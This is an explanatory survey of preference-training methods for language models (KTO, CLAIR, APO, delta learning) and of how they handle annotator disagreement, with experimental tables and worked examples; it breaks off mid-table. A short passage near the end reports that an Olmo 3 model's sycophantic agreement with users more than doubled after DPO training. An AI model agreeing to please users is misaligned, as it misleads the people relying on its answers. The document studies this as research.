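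The researchers also trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for one pass through UltraFeedback. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), TydiQA (questions in several languages) and AlpacaEval 2 (instruction-following, judged by a language model).

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
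| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO's largest advantage was on mathematics, where it scored 13.5 points higher than DPO. On TydiQA, it did worse than both DPO and the model it started from. KTO averaged 39.9 across these four tests and two others, while DPO averaged 36.1.

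In the fourth row of the table, KTO used only one of the two responses to each prompt. This halved the data and left no paired responses, but KTO still did better than DPO. On another dataset, OpenAssistant, the same restriction removed 72% of the training data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting Mistral-7B model beat the dataset's own responses about 63% of the time, compared with 65% for KTO on all the data and 60% for DPO. These differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

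In a further test on Llama-7B, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses and kept all the undesirable ones. With λ_D raised to 13.33, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set of pairs. This is good evidence that KTO doesn't need matched pairs. The labels still came from comparisons, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well KTO works with clicks from a product's users.

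The version of KTO in the table's last row replaces 1 − σ with −ln σ, so contradictory examples keep their influence, as they do in DPO. Its scores on all four tests are close to DPO's, so much of KTO's advantage on this dataset seems to have come from ignoring contradictory examples. This makes sense if many of UltraFeedback's labels are wrong or inconsistent. Replacing the curve with a straight line, which never flattens, reduced the BBH score to 6.1.

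### The human evaluation and perceived value

The researchers also asked people to judge Mistral-7B models trained on OpenAssistant. They started with 256 prompts and skipped those that needed specialist knowledge, which left 214 comparisons for each method. Workers at a data annotation service chose between the model's response and the one in the dataset. They preferred the KTO model's response 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, each with a margin of error of five to six points. GPT-4 preferred them 65.2% and 60.0% of the time, and the difference was not significant. Individual workers agreed with GPT-4 on only about two thirds of the comparisons.

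This is the most direct evidence that people prefer KTO's results, but it comes from one model and one dataset. The workers never compared the two methods' responses with each other.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a theorem may help explain why the gap was larger with human judges. The theorem is that preferences don't determine how much value people perceive in the responses. Suppose A and B have rewards of 0.85 and 0, which corresponds to a vote of seven to three in favor of A. Adding 3 to both rewards changes neither the predicted vote nor the best policy. But with beta at 1 and the reference point fixed at 1, the perceived value of A rises from 0.46 to 0.95 and that of B from 0.27 to 0.88. The same vote could come from people who found both answers disappointing or from people who liked both. The theorem requires the reference point to stay fixed, since raising it by 3 as well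 would cancel the difference.

The theorem gives a good reason to collect approvals as well as comparisons. It is less convincing as an explanation of the human evaluation results, because KTO's labels came from the same preferences that DPO used and so contained no extra information about whether annotators liked either response.

### Binary classifier optimisation

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain learning from approvals without using prospect theory. They train the policy as a classifier that predicts whether a response received a thumbs-up, with the implicit reward r as its score. The loss is −ln σ(r) for a thumbs-up and −ln σ(−r) for a thumbs-down. For any two responses to the same prompt, one approved and one not, the sum of these two losses always exceeds DPO's loss for the pair. Reducing the classifier's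 loss therefore lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss, even though the data contains no pairs.

The ceiling can be very loose. If the approved response has an implicit reward of 5 and the disapproved one has 4, DPO's loss is 0.31 but the classifier's two losses add up to 4.02. Jung and colleagues tighten the ceiling by subtracting a constant from every implicit reward before applying the loss. The best constant for this pair is the midpoint, 4.5, which reduces the total to 0.95. In training, they use the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of approved and disapproved responses. This constant serves a similar purpose to KTO's reference point but requires no mismatched pairs.

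They also correct for differences between the prompts that get thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels in real products. If a model writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up labels will come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down labels from coding prompts, so the two groups will differ in subject as well as quality. The researchers train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the label was a thumbs-up, and weight each thumbs-down example by the predicted odds of a thumbs-up. If the classifier gives a writing prompt an 80% chance of a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down on that prompt has a weight of 4. For a coding prompt with a 20% chance, the weight is 0.25. The correction assumes that the two groups differ only in which prompts they contain.

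Jung and colleagues compared the methods on models with 1.6 and 7 billion parameters. The classifier with the subtracted constant did better than DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. On Anthropic's conversation data, KTO's win rate rose only about half as much as DPO's, which is evidence against any general claim that KTO matches DPO. But the researchers used the same settings across their experiments, which may have hurt KTO if its learning rate was too low.

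The classifier and KTO also differ in how they treat contradictory examples. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), which adapts models to individual users, the classifier keeps gradients informative for every example. The classifier gives an approved response at −5 a weight of 0.993, as DPO does. It can therefore keep learning from hard examples, but wrong labels affect it more than they affect KTO.

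### Later uses of KTO

Developers have used KTO where pairs are hard to obtain. *CCISolver* (2025), a system for repairing code comments that no longer match the code, uses KTO because the task doesn't naturally supply rejected responses.

In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared KTO with SFT on factual questions, using labels from an automatic check rather than from annotators. They ran Qwen3-8B with and without step-by-step reasoning, then marked the reasoning as desirable if only the reasoned answer was correct and undesirable if only the direct answer was. This gave 4,830 desirable and 2,143 undesirable candidates.

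The results were mixed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, KTO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 69.3%, slightly above SFT's 68.2%, but on a test of long factual answers, KTO scored 80.7 and SFT scored 85.0. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, KTO reached 28.5% on SciQ, compared with 36.1% for SFT. That model had not written the training responses, which may have contributed to the poor result.

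Some methods called KTO use a different loss from the original. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), a paper on making models forget particular information, uses a version with the logarithm restored. Contradictory examples keep their influence in this version, so its results are weak evidence of how well the original KTO resists wrong labels.

### Whether KTO describes annotators

KTO's value curve probably doesn't describe how people judge text. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" says that the curve for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from the way people perceive the relative goodness of text. An annotator rating an answer about sleep isn't choosing between gambles, and never sees the log ratio that KTO treats as the outcome, because it measures how far training has changed the model's probability of producing that answer.

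The developer sets the degree of loss aversion in KTO rather than measuring it, and the default weights include none. The recommended range gives desirable examples at least as much total influence as undesirable ones, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that people weigh losses of money more heavily than gains. In the experiments on Zephyr, halving λ_D, the weight on desirable examples, made undesirable examples count twice as much as desirable ones, close to the human estimate of 2.25. The BBH score fell from 52.6 to 30.5 and the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 47.0, though a coding score rose slightly. These tests measure whether answers are correct rather than how people feel about them, but the results don't support the idea that KTO works by copying human loss aversion.

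Even for money, the estimates describe a typical person better than any particular one. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of their gambles in later sessions, the amounts correlated at only 0.55 on average from one session to the next. Some researchers also dispute loss aversion itself. Collins discusses critiques by Yechiam and by Gal and Rucker in *Kahneman and Tversky's “debatable” loss aversion assumption*, but isn't fully persuaded.

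Liu and colleagues extend the psychological account by adding the distortion of probabilities that KTO left out. Their method limits each token's probability ratio in the loss to between about 0.22 and 4.48, and regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, KTO and another method, training on fresh responses from the policy gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed dataset. With the two changes, training on the fixed dataset did about as well as training on fresh responses.

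The result is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the psychological theory behind it is right. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. The approach also worked on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers and how people perceive probability seems to have little to do with success. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory isn't guaranteed to extend to generated text.

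A developer can use KTO without accepting the psychology behind it, but the loss still depends on assumptions about the labels. It treats a thumbs-up the same way whoever gave it and whatever the prompt, because all the responses in a batch share one reference point. It also assumes that a label that strongly contradicts the policy is more likely to be wrong than correct. This is more plausible for casual clicks than for the judgements of specialists, whose most valuable labels may be the ones that contradict the policy.

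## CLAIR: making preference pairs by minimal revision

A preference label doesn't identify which differences between the two responses led to it, and some pairs differ in almost every way. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cite a dataset in which paired responses are just two replies to the same Reddit post.

Training can use any of these differences to lower the loss. More data helps if the irrelevant differences vary at random, because each then appears in preferred responses about as often as in rejected ones. It doesn't help if the preferred responses are consistently longer or come from a model with its own style.

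CLAIR is meant to keep irrelevant differences out of preference pairs. A reviser, normally a stronger language model, improves an answer from the model being trained while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. Nobody compares the two afterwards, so the label is correct only if the reviser did improve the answer.

### The reviser's instructions

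D'Oosterlinck and colleagues told GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher and minimally improve a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging. It had to copy every part it didn't correct and could not mention that the result was a revision. Without that last rule, the trained model might have learned to present its answers as corrections. GPT-4-turbo reasoned step by step about what to improve before writing the revision.

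The researchers discarded revisions that broke the required format. They also discarded revisions that changed the answer's length too much, which mostly happened when GPT-4-turbo had misunderstood the task. These checks left 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts. Neither check tests whether a revision is better than the original.

In the paper's example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer gives the number of restaurants in Paris as two, then as three. It concludes that the phrase is highly relevant and ends by asking the user to rate the relevance, which was the model's task.

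GPT-4-turbo kept the outline and the verdict. It corrected the count from two to three, listed the three restaurants beside it, added that they make up 60% of the table, and dropped the closing question. These changes correct an error or make the answer more useful. But it also wrote that the figures reflect the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which the table doesn't show and the user hadn't asked about. The request for a more engaging answer may explain this claim. The preference label applies to all the changes together, so training on the pair encourages the unsupported claim as well as the correct count.

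The revisions were also larger than the name suggests. On average, turning an original answer into its revision took 1,108 single-character edits, roughly the number of characters in 200 English words. The average distance was 1,258 edits between two answers sampled separately from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 1,607 between one of its answers and one that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. CLAIR pairs are therefore much closer than pairs written independently by two models, but only slightly closer than pairs sampled from the same model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note in the published version of their paper that nobody knows how much revision is best for training.

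### Anchored preference optimisation

A preference pair also doesn't show whether the preferred response is good enough to imitate. Suppose a model's answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, and a developer trains it on pairs in which the preferred response deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. If training makes the preferred responses more likely, the model may get worse. This could easily happen with public data such as UltraFeedback, where about 80% of the preferred responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

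DPO doesn't control whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely. Anchored preference optimisation (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced together with CLAIR, is a family of losses that let the developer choose the direction. Write r₁ for the implicit reward of the preferred response and r₂ for that of the rejected one. The two main versions are

APO-zero loss = −σ(r₁) + σ(r₂)

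APO-down loss = σ(r₁) − σ(r₁ − r₂)

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits data in which the preferred responses are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more. It suits cases where the model's own responses are already better than the preferred ones, as with the model at 9 out of 10.

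The table compares three outcomes of training on one pair. In each, the two responses' implicit rewards differ by 1, so DPO's loss is the same.

| Outcome | r₁ | r₂ | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses become more likely | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
| The preferred one rises and the rejected one falls | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| Both responses become less likely | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.31 | −0.20 | −0.35 |

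APO-zero's loss is lowest in the middle row and APO-down's in the last.

APO-down lowers only the rejected response at first. Both rewards are zero at the start of training, so the two terms that contain r₁ cancel in the gradient and the preferred response stays where it is. As the rejected response falls, the loss starts to pull the preferred response down too, until r₁ is half of r₂. If r₂ has reached −2, for example, the loss pulls r₁ towards −1. This calculation assumes the two probabilities can move independently, which they can't in a real model.

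APO-zero is closely related to KTO. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues define a version of KTO for pairs, KTO-pair, with the loss

−σ(r₁ − β · KL) − σ(β · KL − r₂)

When the KL divergence is zero, this equals the APO-zero loss minus 1, because σ(−r₂) = 1 − σ(r₂). A developer therefore gets APO-zero by splitting each pair into two labels, weighting them equally and fixing KTO's reference point at zero. Like KTO, APO-zero has a flat curve and can harm a strong model if the responses labelled desirable are worse than what the model already writes.

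### The experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

- **CLAIR:** GPT-4-turbo's revision of the Llama model's answer, preferred to the original.
- **On-policy judge:** two answers from the Llama model, with GPT-4-turbo choosing the better one.
- **Off-policy judge:** answers from other models, with the judgements already in UltraFeedback.
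- **Stronger Preferred:** an answer that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, preferred to the Llama model's answer.

The researchers trained the Llama model on each dataset with five objectives: DPO, KTO-pair, APO-zero, APO-down and SFT on the preferred responses alone. Each run made 18 passes through the data, and they tested a checkpoint after every pass.

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, on which GPT-3.5-turbo checks whether a model's response matches the answer. Model rankings on this test correlate at 0.96 with those from people's votes in Chatbot Arena. Before training, the Llama model scored 41.45%, 17 points behind GPT-4-turbo. The table shows the best checkpoint's change in points on the June 2024 version of the test, with the average change over all 18 checkpoints in brackets.

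| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 (−1.68) | 2.15 (0.79) | 0.95 (−1.63) | 7.65 (2.93) | −1.05 (−5.22) |
| On-policy judge | 4.00 (0.56) | 2.45 (−0.51) | 0.65 (−0.91) | 4.65 (0.02) | 3.65 (1.60) |
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 (−0.74) | −1.00 (−2.89) | −1.95 (−1.63) | 0.80 (−1.99) | 2.70 (0.64) |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 (−6.94) | −1.20 (−5.21) | 2.45 (0.49) | −1.70 (−2.72) | −6.50 (−12.51) |

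(The SFT figures for the off-policy data must contain a misprint, since the best checkpoint can't score below the average.)

CLAIR with APO-zero gave the largest gain, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. The APO results fit the argument about anchoring. APO-zero's best checkpoint beat APO-down's on CLAIR and on-policy data, whose preferred responses tend to be better than the model's usual output. APO-down did better on the off-policy data, where weaker models wrote most of the preferred responses.

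The comparison with Stronger Preferred is the best evidence for minimal revision. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response in both datasets, and the Llama model wrote the rejected one. With every objective that used pairs, the best checkpoint scored lower after training on the separately written answers than on the revisions. Poor answers can't explain this, because SFT on the separately written answers alone raised the score by 2.45 points. The problem was contrasting them with the Llama model's answers, from which they differed in too many irrelevant ways. This problem wasn't visible in the training curves, since the implicit rewards developed similarly on both datasets.

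However, CLAIR's advantage depended on the objective. With DPO, its best gain was 0.55 points, less than with either judged dataset. On held-out pairs, DPO first raised the implicit rewards, as APO-zero does, but later lowered them, as APO-down does, which is the wrong direction when the preferred responses are better than the model's own.

### How robust the 7.65-point gain is

The figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which the researchers chose using the same test they report, and this favours lucky results. The average gain over the run, 2.93 points, avoids this bias but includes checkpoints that no developer would use. The test has 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. CLAIR's 3-point lead over the best on-policy result is a difference of about 30 questions.

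More than half of the improvement came from trivia questions. Accuracy on the 267 questions from TriviaQA rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, while accuracy on the 231 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Training on the on-policy judge data, which contained no text from a stronger model, also raised the TriviaQA score, to 42.4%, so the revisions probably didn't teach the model many new facts. Some of the gain may have come from how the model phrased its answers or how readily it gave a definite answer.

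On the August 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, which uses different questions, CLAIR's lead was much smaller. With APO-zero, the best checkpoint gained 5.95 points using CLAIR pairs and 5.35 using the on-policy pairs. CLAIR's lead was larger in the average over checkpoints, where it gained 4.39 points and the best on-policy run gained 3.06.

On AlpacaEval 2, with scores corrected for response length, the on-policy pairs raised the score by 7.63 points with APO-down, while CLAIR raised it by 5.08 with APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give MixEval-Hard more weight because its questions have known answers, and they suspect that the length correction fails for models that always write long responses. But the revision prompt also asked for clarity and engagement, and a test of correct answers can miss changes in clarity or engagement.

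The researchers also split the CLAIR pairs into single responses and trained on them with KTO's loss, fixing the reference point at zero. With equal weights, this loss adds up over each pair to the APO-zero loss plus a constant, so the results should have been similar. But the best result on the June test was a gain of 1.40 points, and the average was a loss of 1.49. The difference isn't necessarily chance, because splitting the pairs changes the number of examples and which ones share a batch. Still, it suggests that the 7.65-point gain was sensitive to details that have little to do with minimal revision.

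No humans judged the trained models. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues accept that human judgements best measure whether a model matches human preferences, but say they can be prohibitively expensive to collect. The experiment is reasonable evidence that close pairs work better than distant ones when a stronger model writes the preferred half. It is weaker evidence that pairs made by revision work better than pairs made by judging two of the model's own answers.

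### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preferred responses can improve a model even when they are worse than its own, because the model learns from the difference between the two responses in each pair. The example of a model at 9 out of 10 implies that such responses are dangerous, but a model that learns what separates an 8 from a 6 may be able to use that to improve its own 9s.

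Their simplest test counted the sections with bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 such sections on average. After SFT on responses with three sections, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the number to 1.1. When both responses in each pair had three sections, the model wrote 6.1, close to the original 5.9.

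The model therefore went far beyond anything in its training data. This is encouraging if the developer wants the difference, but a problem otherwise, since a preference for three headings over two doesn't imply that anyone wants 81. Training can exaggerate a small, consistent difference, which strengthens the case for controlling what differs within a pair.

Geng and colleagues also tried the idea at full scale. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model whose developers had done preference training on responses from large models, which GPT-4o had scored at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from Qwen 2.5 models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred. GPT-4o's judgments matched this rule on 80.5% of the pairs. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4, compared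 with 63.0 for the original data. The larger Qwen model itself averaged only 57.5.

To see how much the size of the difference matters, Geng and colleagues trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average difference in rating grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Two pairings made the model worse, those that preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to the 32-billion or 14-billion model's. In both cases, the preferred and rejected responses all became less likely during training. The researchers suspect that when both responses in a pair are much better than the model's own, DPO teaches it to avoid good answers. APO-zero might have helped, since it makes the preferred response more likely, but they didn't test it.

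They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. The student classifier, its two teachers and the correct rule can each be represented as an arrow. The better teacher's arrow points closer to the correct direction, so subtracting the worse teacher's arrow from it gives an arrow that points partly in the correct direction, even if both teachers are poor. This arrow also contains the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions those errors rarely line up with the student's own, so the student can improve if training stops before it learns them.

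The proof assumes that errors are unsystematic in this sense. Two language models may instead differ in the same irrelevant way on every prompt.

### Differences that identify the model

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine this problem. Let p₁ be the fraction of preferred responses that have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and p₂ the fraction of rejected ones. Someone who looked only at this feature could pick out the preferred response with accuracy

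1/2 + |p₁ − p₂|/2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred response 75% of the time. Drawing responses from many models reduces this figure, provided that the models that often use bullet points supply both preferred and rejected responses, but collecting more prompts doesn't.

Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a dataset made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, and generated new responses with various fixed pairs of models from the same family. Training on the original data, in which a language model had judged responses from many models, raised the average score on four tests by 4.80 points. Training on the new data lowered it by 0.14 points on average. However, the policies ranked responses correctly more often when training on the new data, as one would expect if they had learned to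 recognise which model wrote each response.

The models' responses differed in style. On school mathematics questions, a simple classifier separated preferred responses from rejected ones using only features such as bold text and heading marks, not length. It scored 83% for two OLMo 2 models and 100% for another pair, where 50% is chance. The researchers didn't remove these features and retrain, so they haven't shown directly that style caused the poor results. As an indirect test, they drew responses from nine models without using a judge. This raised the average gain for Gemma2-2B-it from 0.82 to 2.00 points but didn't help Mistral-7B-Instruct.

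These findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who also tried their method on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and found that it matched the original data. The two teams trained different models on responses from different generators, so either result may depend on those choices.

The formula also applies to CLAIR, where the reviser, GPT-4-turbo, always writes the preferred response and the model being trained always writes the rejected one. Because the reviser copies much of the original answer, most features are equally common in preferred and rejected responses. But if it adds a flourish to 40% of the answers and never removes one, looking only for the flourish identifies the revision 70% of the time.

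*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) measures how much of the difference between the two responses in a pair is wanted. Its score is the gap between their rewards, according to a reward model, divided by the distance between them. This distance combines the number of token edits with the difference in log-probability under the reference model. If two pairs have the same reward gap but the responses in one are four times as far apart, that pair's score is about a quarter as high.

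Across models trained on different datasets, the average score had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. This supports the idea behind CLAIR, although Huang and Goyal used a reward model to determine which differences were wanted and did not test revisions.

They also compared two ways of labelling the same responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT and the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct. When a reward model chose the better response in each pair, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval rose from 14.2 to 20.0. When Gemma's response was always labelled as preferred, the score fell to 10.3. The reward model had chosen Gemma's response about 70% of the time, so the lower score came from labelling about 30% of pairs differently. The trained model also picked up features that distinguished Gemma's responses, such as more emojis.

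A developer can apply the same principle without a reviser by sampling several responses to a prompt and choosing two with a large reward gap and a small distance between them. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, pairs chosen this way worked better than the original pairs for every source of responses that Huang and Goyal tried. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler method used for a Japanese model. The developers had a model score several responses to each prompt and kept the best and worst. For ordinary prompts, they required a gap of at least 2 points out of 10 and dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

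### APO and delta learning in released models

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, used APO to train SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. *SmolLM3* (2025) describes two sources of preference pairs: the Tülu 3 preference data, and new pairs in which a response from Qwen3-32B is preferred to one from Qwen3-0.6B. Neither source consists of minimal revisions, so SmolLM3 is evidence about APO, not CLAIR. Hugging Face reports that APO did better than DPO in internal tests but gives no figures. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), an outside summary of the company's training guide, credits APO-zero with a gain of 15 to 20 points on tests of instruction-following. That gain is relative to the model after SFT, so it doesn't show how much APO added over DPO.

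The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning for its open Olmo 3 models, but with DPO as the objective. Its report, *Olmo 3* (2025), explains that responses no longer useful for SFT became useful again when the developers paired them with much worse ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data contains 125,000 pairs in which a Qwen3-32B response is preferred to a Qwen3-0.6B one, another 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

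The same paper found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing to please the user) more than doubled after DPO. The rate was lower when the researchers trained only on the judged pairs than when they trained only on the delta learning pairs. As the paper's title indicates, the training data was neutral, so the model could learn to agree without anyone rewarding agreement. A consistent contrast between the two Qwen models could have been enough to teach it this behavior.

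### What CLAIR assumes about the reviser

A judge only has to recognise the better of two answers, but CLAIR's reviser has to find what is wrong with an answer and write a better one. CLAIR therefore loses part of the benefit of training on judgements, which is that people can often judge work they couldn't produce. The reviser also needs more knowledge than the model it corrects. If GPT-4-turbo had learned a common misconception about sleep, it could replace a correct statement with a false one, and the response containing the false statement would be labelled as preferred.

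The method also assumes that the changes are improvements. The prompt always asked for a better answer and didn't give the reviser the option of leaving a good one unchanged, so some changes may not have improved the answer. The method automatically labels every revision as preferred, so the data doesn't record doubt or disagreement. If ten people compared the restaurant answers and four of them disliked the remark about culinary capitals, the pair wouldn't reflect their votes. A developer could cheaply check whether the revisions are improvements by asking people to compare a few hundred of them with the originals, without telling them which was which.

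Finally, CLAIR assumes that a short instruction captures the developer's goal. "Clearer, more correct and more engaging" doesn't specify what to do when a livelier answer would be less precise. GPT-4-turbo's handling of such conflicts depended on its training, which reflected the choices of OpenAI and its annotators. Those people never saw the Llama model's answers, and the trained model's users had no say in the revisions. Human aims enter the data only through the instruction and the reviser's training. The instruction is at least easy to change, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest, for example, telling the reviser not to make answers longer.

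If a developer's model is already the most capable available, there is no stronger model to use as the reviser. Experts could revise the answers instead, at much greater expense. Geng and colleagues suggest damaging existing responses in specific ways. The original would then be the preferred half of the pair, and the reviser would only need to know how to make an answer worse.

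## When annotators disagree: what each method does with a split vote

Seven of the ten annotators preferred A, the short answer to the sleep question, and three preferred B, the long plan. CLAIR doesn't collect votes like these. RLHF, DPO and KTO can all train on them, but don't all produce the same policy.

### The vote in RLHF and DPO

DPO's loss on the ten votes is lowest when the implicit rewards of A and B differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Dividing this gap by beta and taking exponentials gives the odds of A over B under the best policy:

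π(A)/π(B) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B)) × (7/3)^(1/β)

Ideal RLHF reaches the same odds, because it has the same best policy for a reward gap of 0.85.

Suppose that A and B are the only possible responses and that the reference model is ten times as likely to give B. The odds of A over B start at 0.1. With beta at 0.5, a 7-to-3 vote for A multiplies the odds by (7/3)², or about 5.4, which raises them to 0.54. The policy then gives A 35% of the time, so B, the minority's choice, is still more likely. With beta at 0.1, the factor is (7/3)¹⁰ and the odds rise to about 478. The two responses are equally likely when beta is about 0.37.

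The table shows how often the best policy gives A for three different votes, with the same reference model.

| Vote for A | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.5 | Beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9% | 10% | 13% |
| 70% | 19% | 35% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 47% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

The policy reproduces the vote share exactly if beta is 1 and the reference model has no preference between the two answers. Lowering beta makes the minority's choice less likely, and as beta approaches zero, the policy gives only the majority's choice. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse, a term they take from Xiao and colleagues.

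### The vote in KTO

Splitting the ten votes gives KTO seven desirable and three undesirable labels for A, and the reverse for B. Write u_A and u_B for each response's distance from the reference point, which training treats as fixed. Since 1 − σ(−u) equals σ(u), the average loss on A's labels is

0.7 λ_D(1 − σ(u_A)) + 0.3 λ_U σ(u_A) = 0.7 λ_D + (0.3 λ_U − 0.7 λ_D) σ(u_A)

and the average loss on B's labels is

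0.3 λ_D + (0.7 λ_U − 0.3 λ_D) σ(u_B)

With both weights at 1, the coefficient of σ(u_A) is −0.4 and that of σ(u_B) is 0.4, so training pushes A up and B down. If A receives a share p of the votes, the coefficients are 1 − 2p and 2p − 1, so any majority for A has the same effect, but its strength depends on the size of the majority. The coefficients have magnitude 0.02 when A wins 51% of the votes and 1 when the vote is unanimous.

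Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that with equal weights a KTO update always makes the majority's choice more likely relative to the minority's, whereas DPO's best policy can favour the minority's choice. They conclude that KTO has better worst-case results on contradictory feedback. However, they are comparing one KTO update with the end point of DPO training. DPO's updates also raise A relative to B until the implicit reward gap reaches 0.85. KTO's loss on these labels has no such stopping point, so its updates keep raising A relative to B, by smaller and smaller amounts as the curve flattens. The size of the majority affects only the speed.

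Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer wants the model to learn from a vote of 51 to 49. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as John Rawls's, which judges social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

Unequal weights change the share of the vote a response needs. The loss pushes a response up only if the share of votes for it, divided by the share against it, exceeds λ_U/λ_D. If λ_U is 3 and λ_D is 1, a response needs more than 75% of the vote. A has 70% and B has 30%, so training pushes both down, and it pushes B nine times as hard when both are at the same distance from the reference point. The probability they lose goes to responses that nobody voted on. Swapping the weights lowers the threshold to 25%, so both answers rise.

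KTO's weights mainly balance unequal numbers of labels, but they also set this approval threshold. Splitting pairs always produces equal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels, so the recommended range allows λ_D to be up to 1.5 times λ_U, which can lower the threshold to as little as 40%. When users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels directly, the approval rates of two answers don't have to add up to 100%. Both answers could have 70% approval, and with equal weights KTO would make both more likely.

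### The vote in CLAIR

With CLAIR, a single reviser decides what counts as a better response. If the reviser lengthened A to make it more engaging, the longer version would become the preferred response, even though seven of the ten annotators chose the short answer. DPO would then treat the resulting pair as if the vote had been unanimous.

### What one reward records when the reasons are hidden

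The vote of seven to three doesn't show why the annotators disagreed. The three in the minority might have chronic insomnia and need a detailed plan. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions for that part of the dataset, or a passing mood.

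When annotators disagree, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on their comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their positions on each ballot. The proof that the model ranks responses this way assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. When the loss is at its lowest, the wins that the model predicts for each response add up to that response's wins in the data. Predicted wins rise with the reward, so a response that won more often must have a higher reward.

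The response that wins the most comparisons isn't always the one people value most on average. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 customers would each gain one point of value if the chatbot left the grant out, and the other 20 would each gain ten if it mentioned it. Mentioning the grant would produce 200 points in total and leaving it out would produce 80, but mentioning it would lose 80% of the comparisons.

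The ranking can also be wrong when the majority is right. Suppose the sleep question has two more answers, C and D, and annotators would rate the four answers out of 10 as follows, always choosing the one they rate higher in each pair.

| Answer | Rating by each of the seven | Rating by each of the three | Average rating | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 70% |
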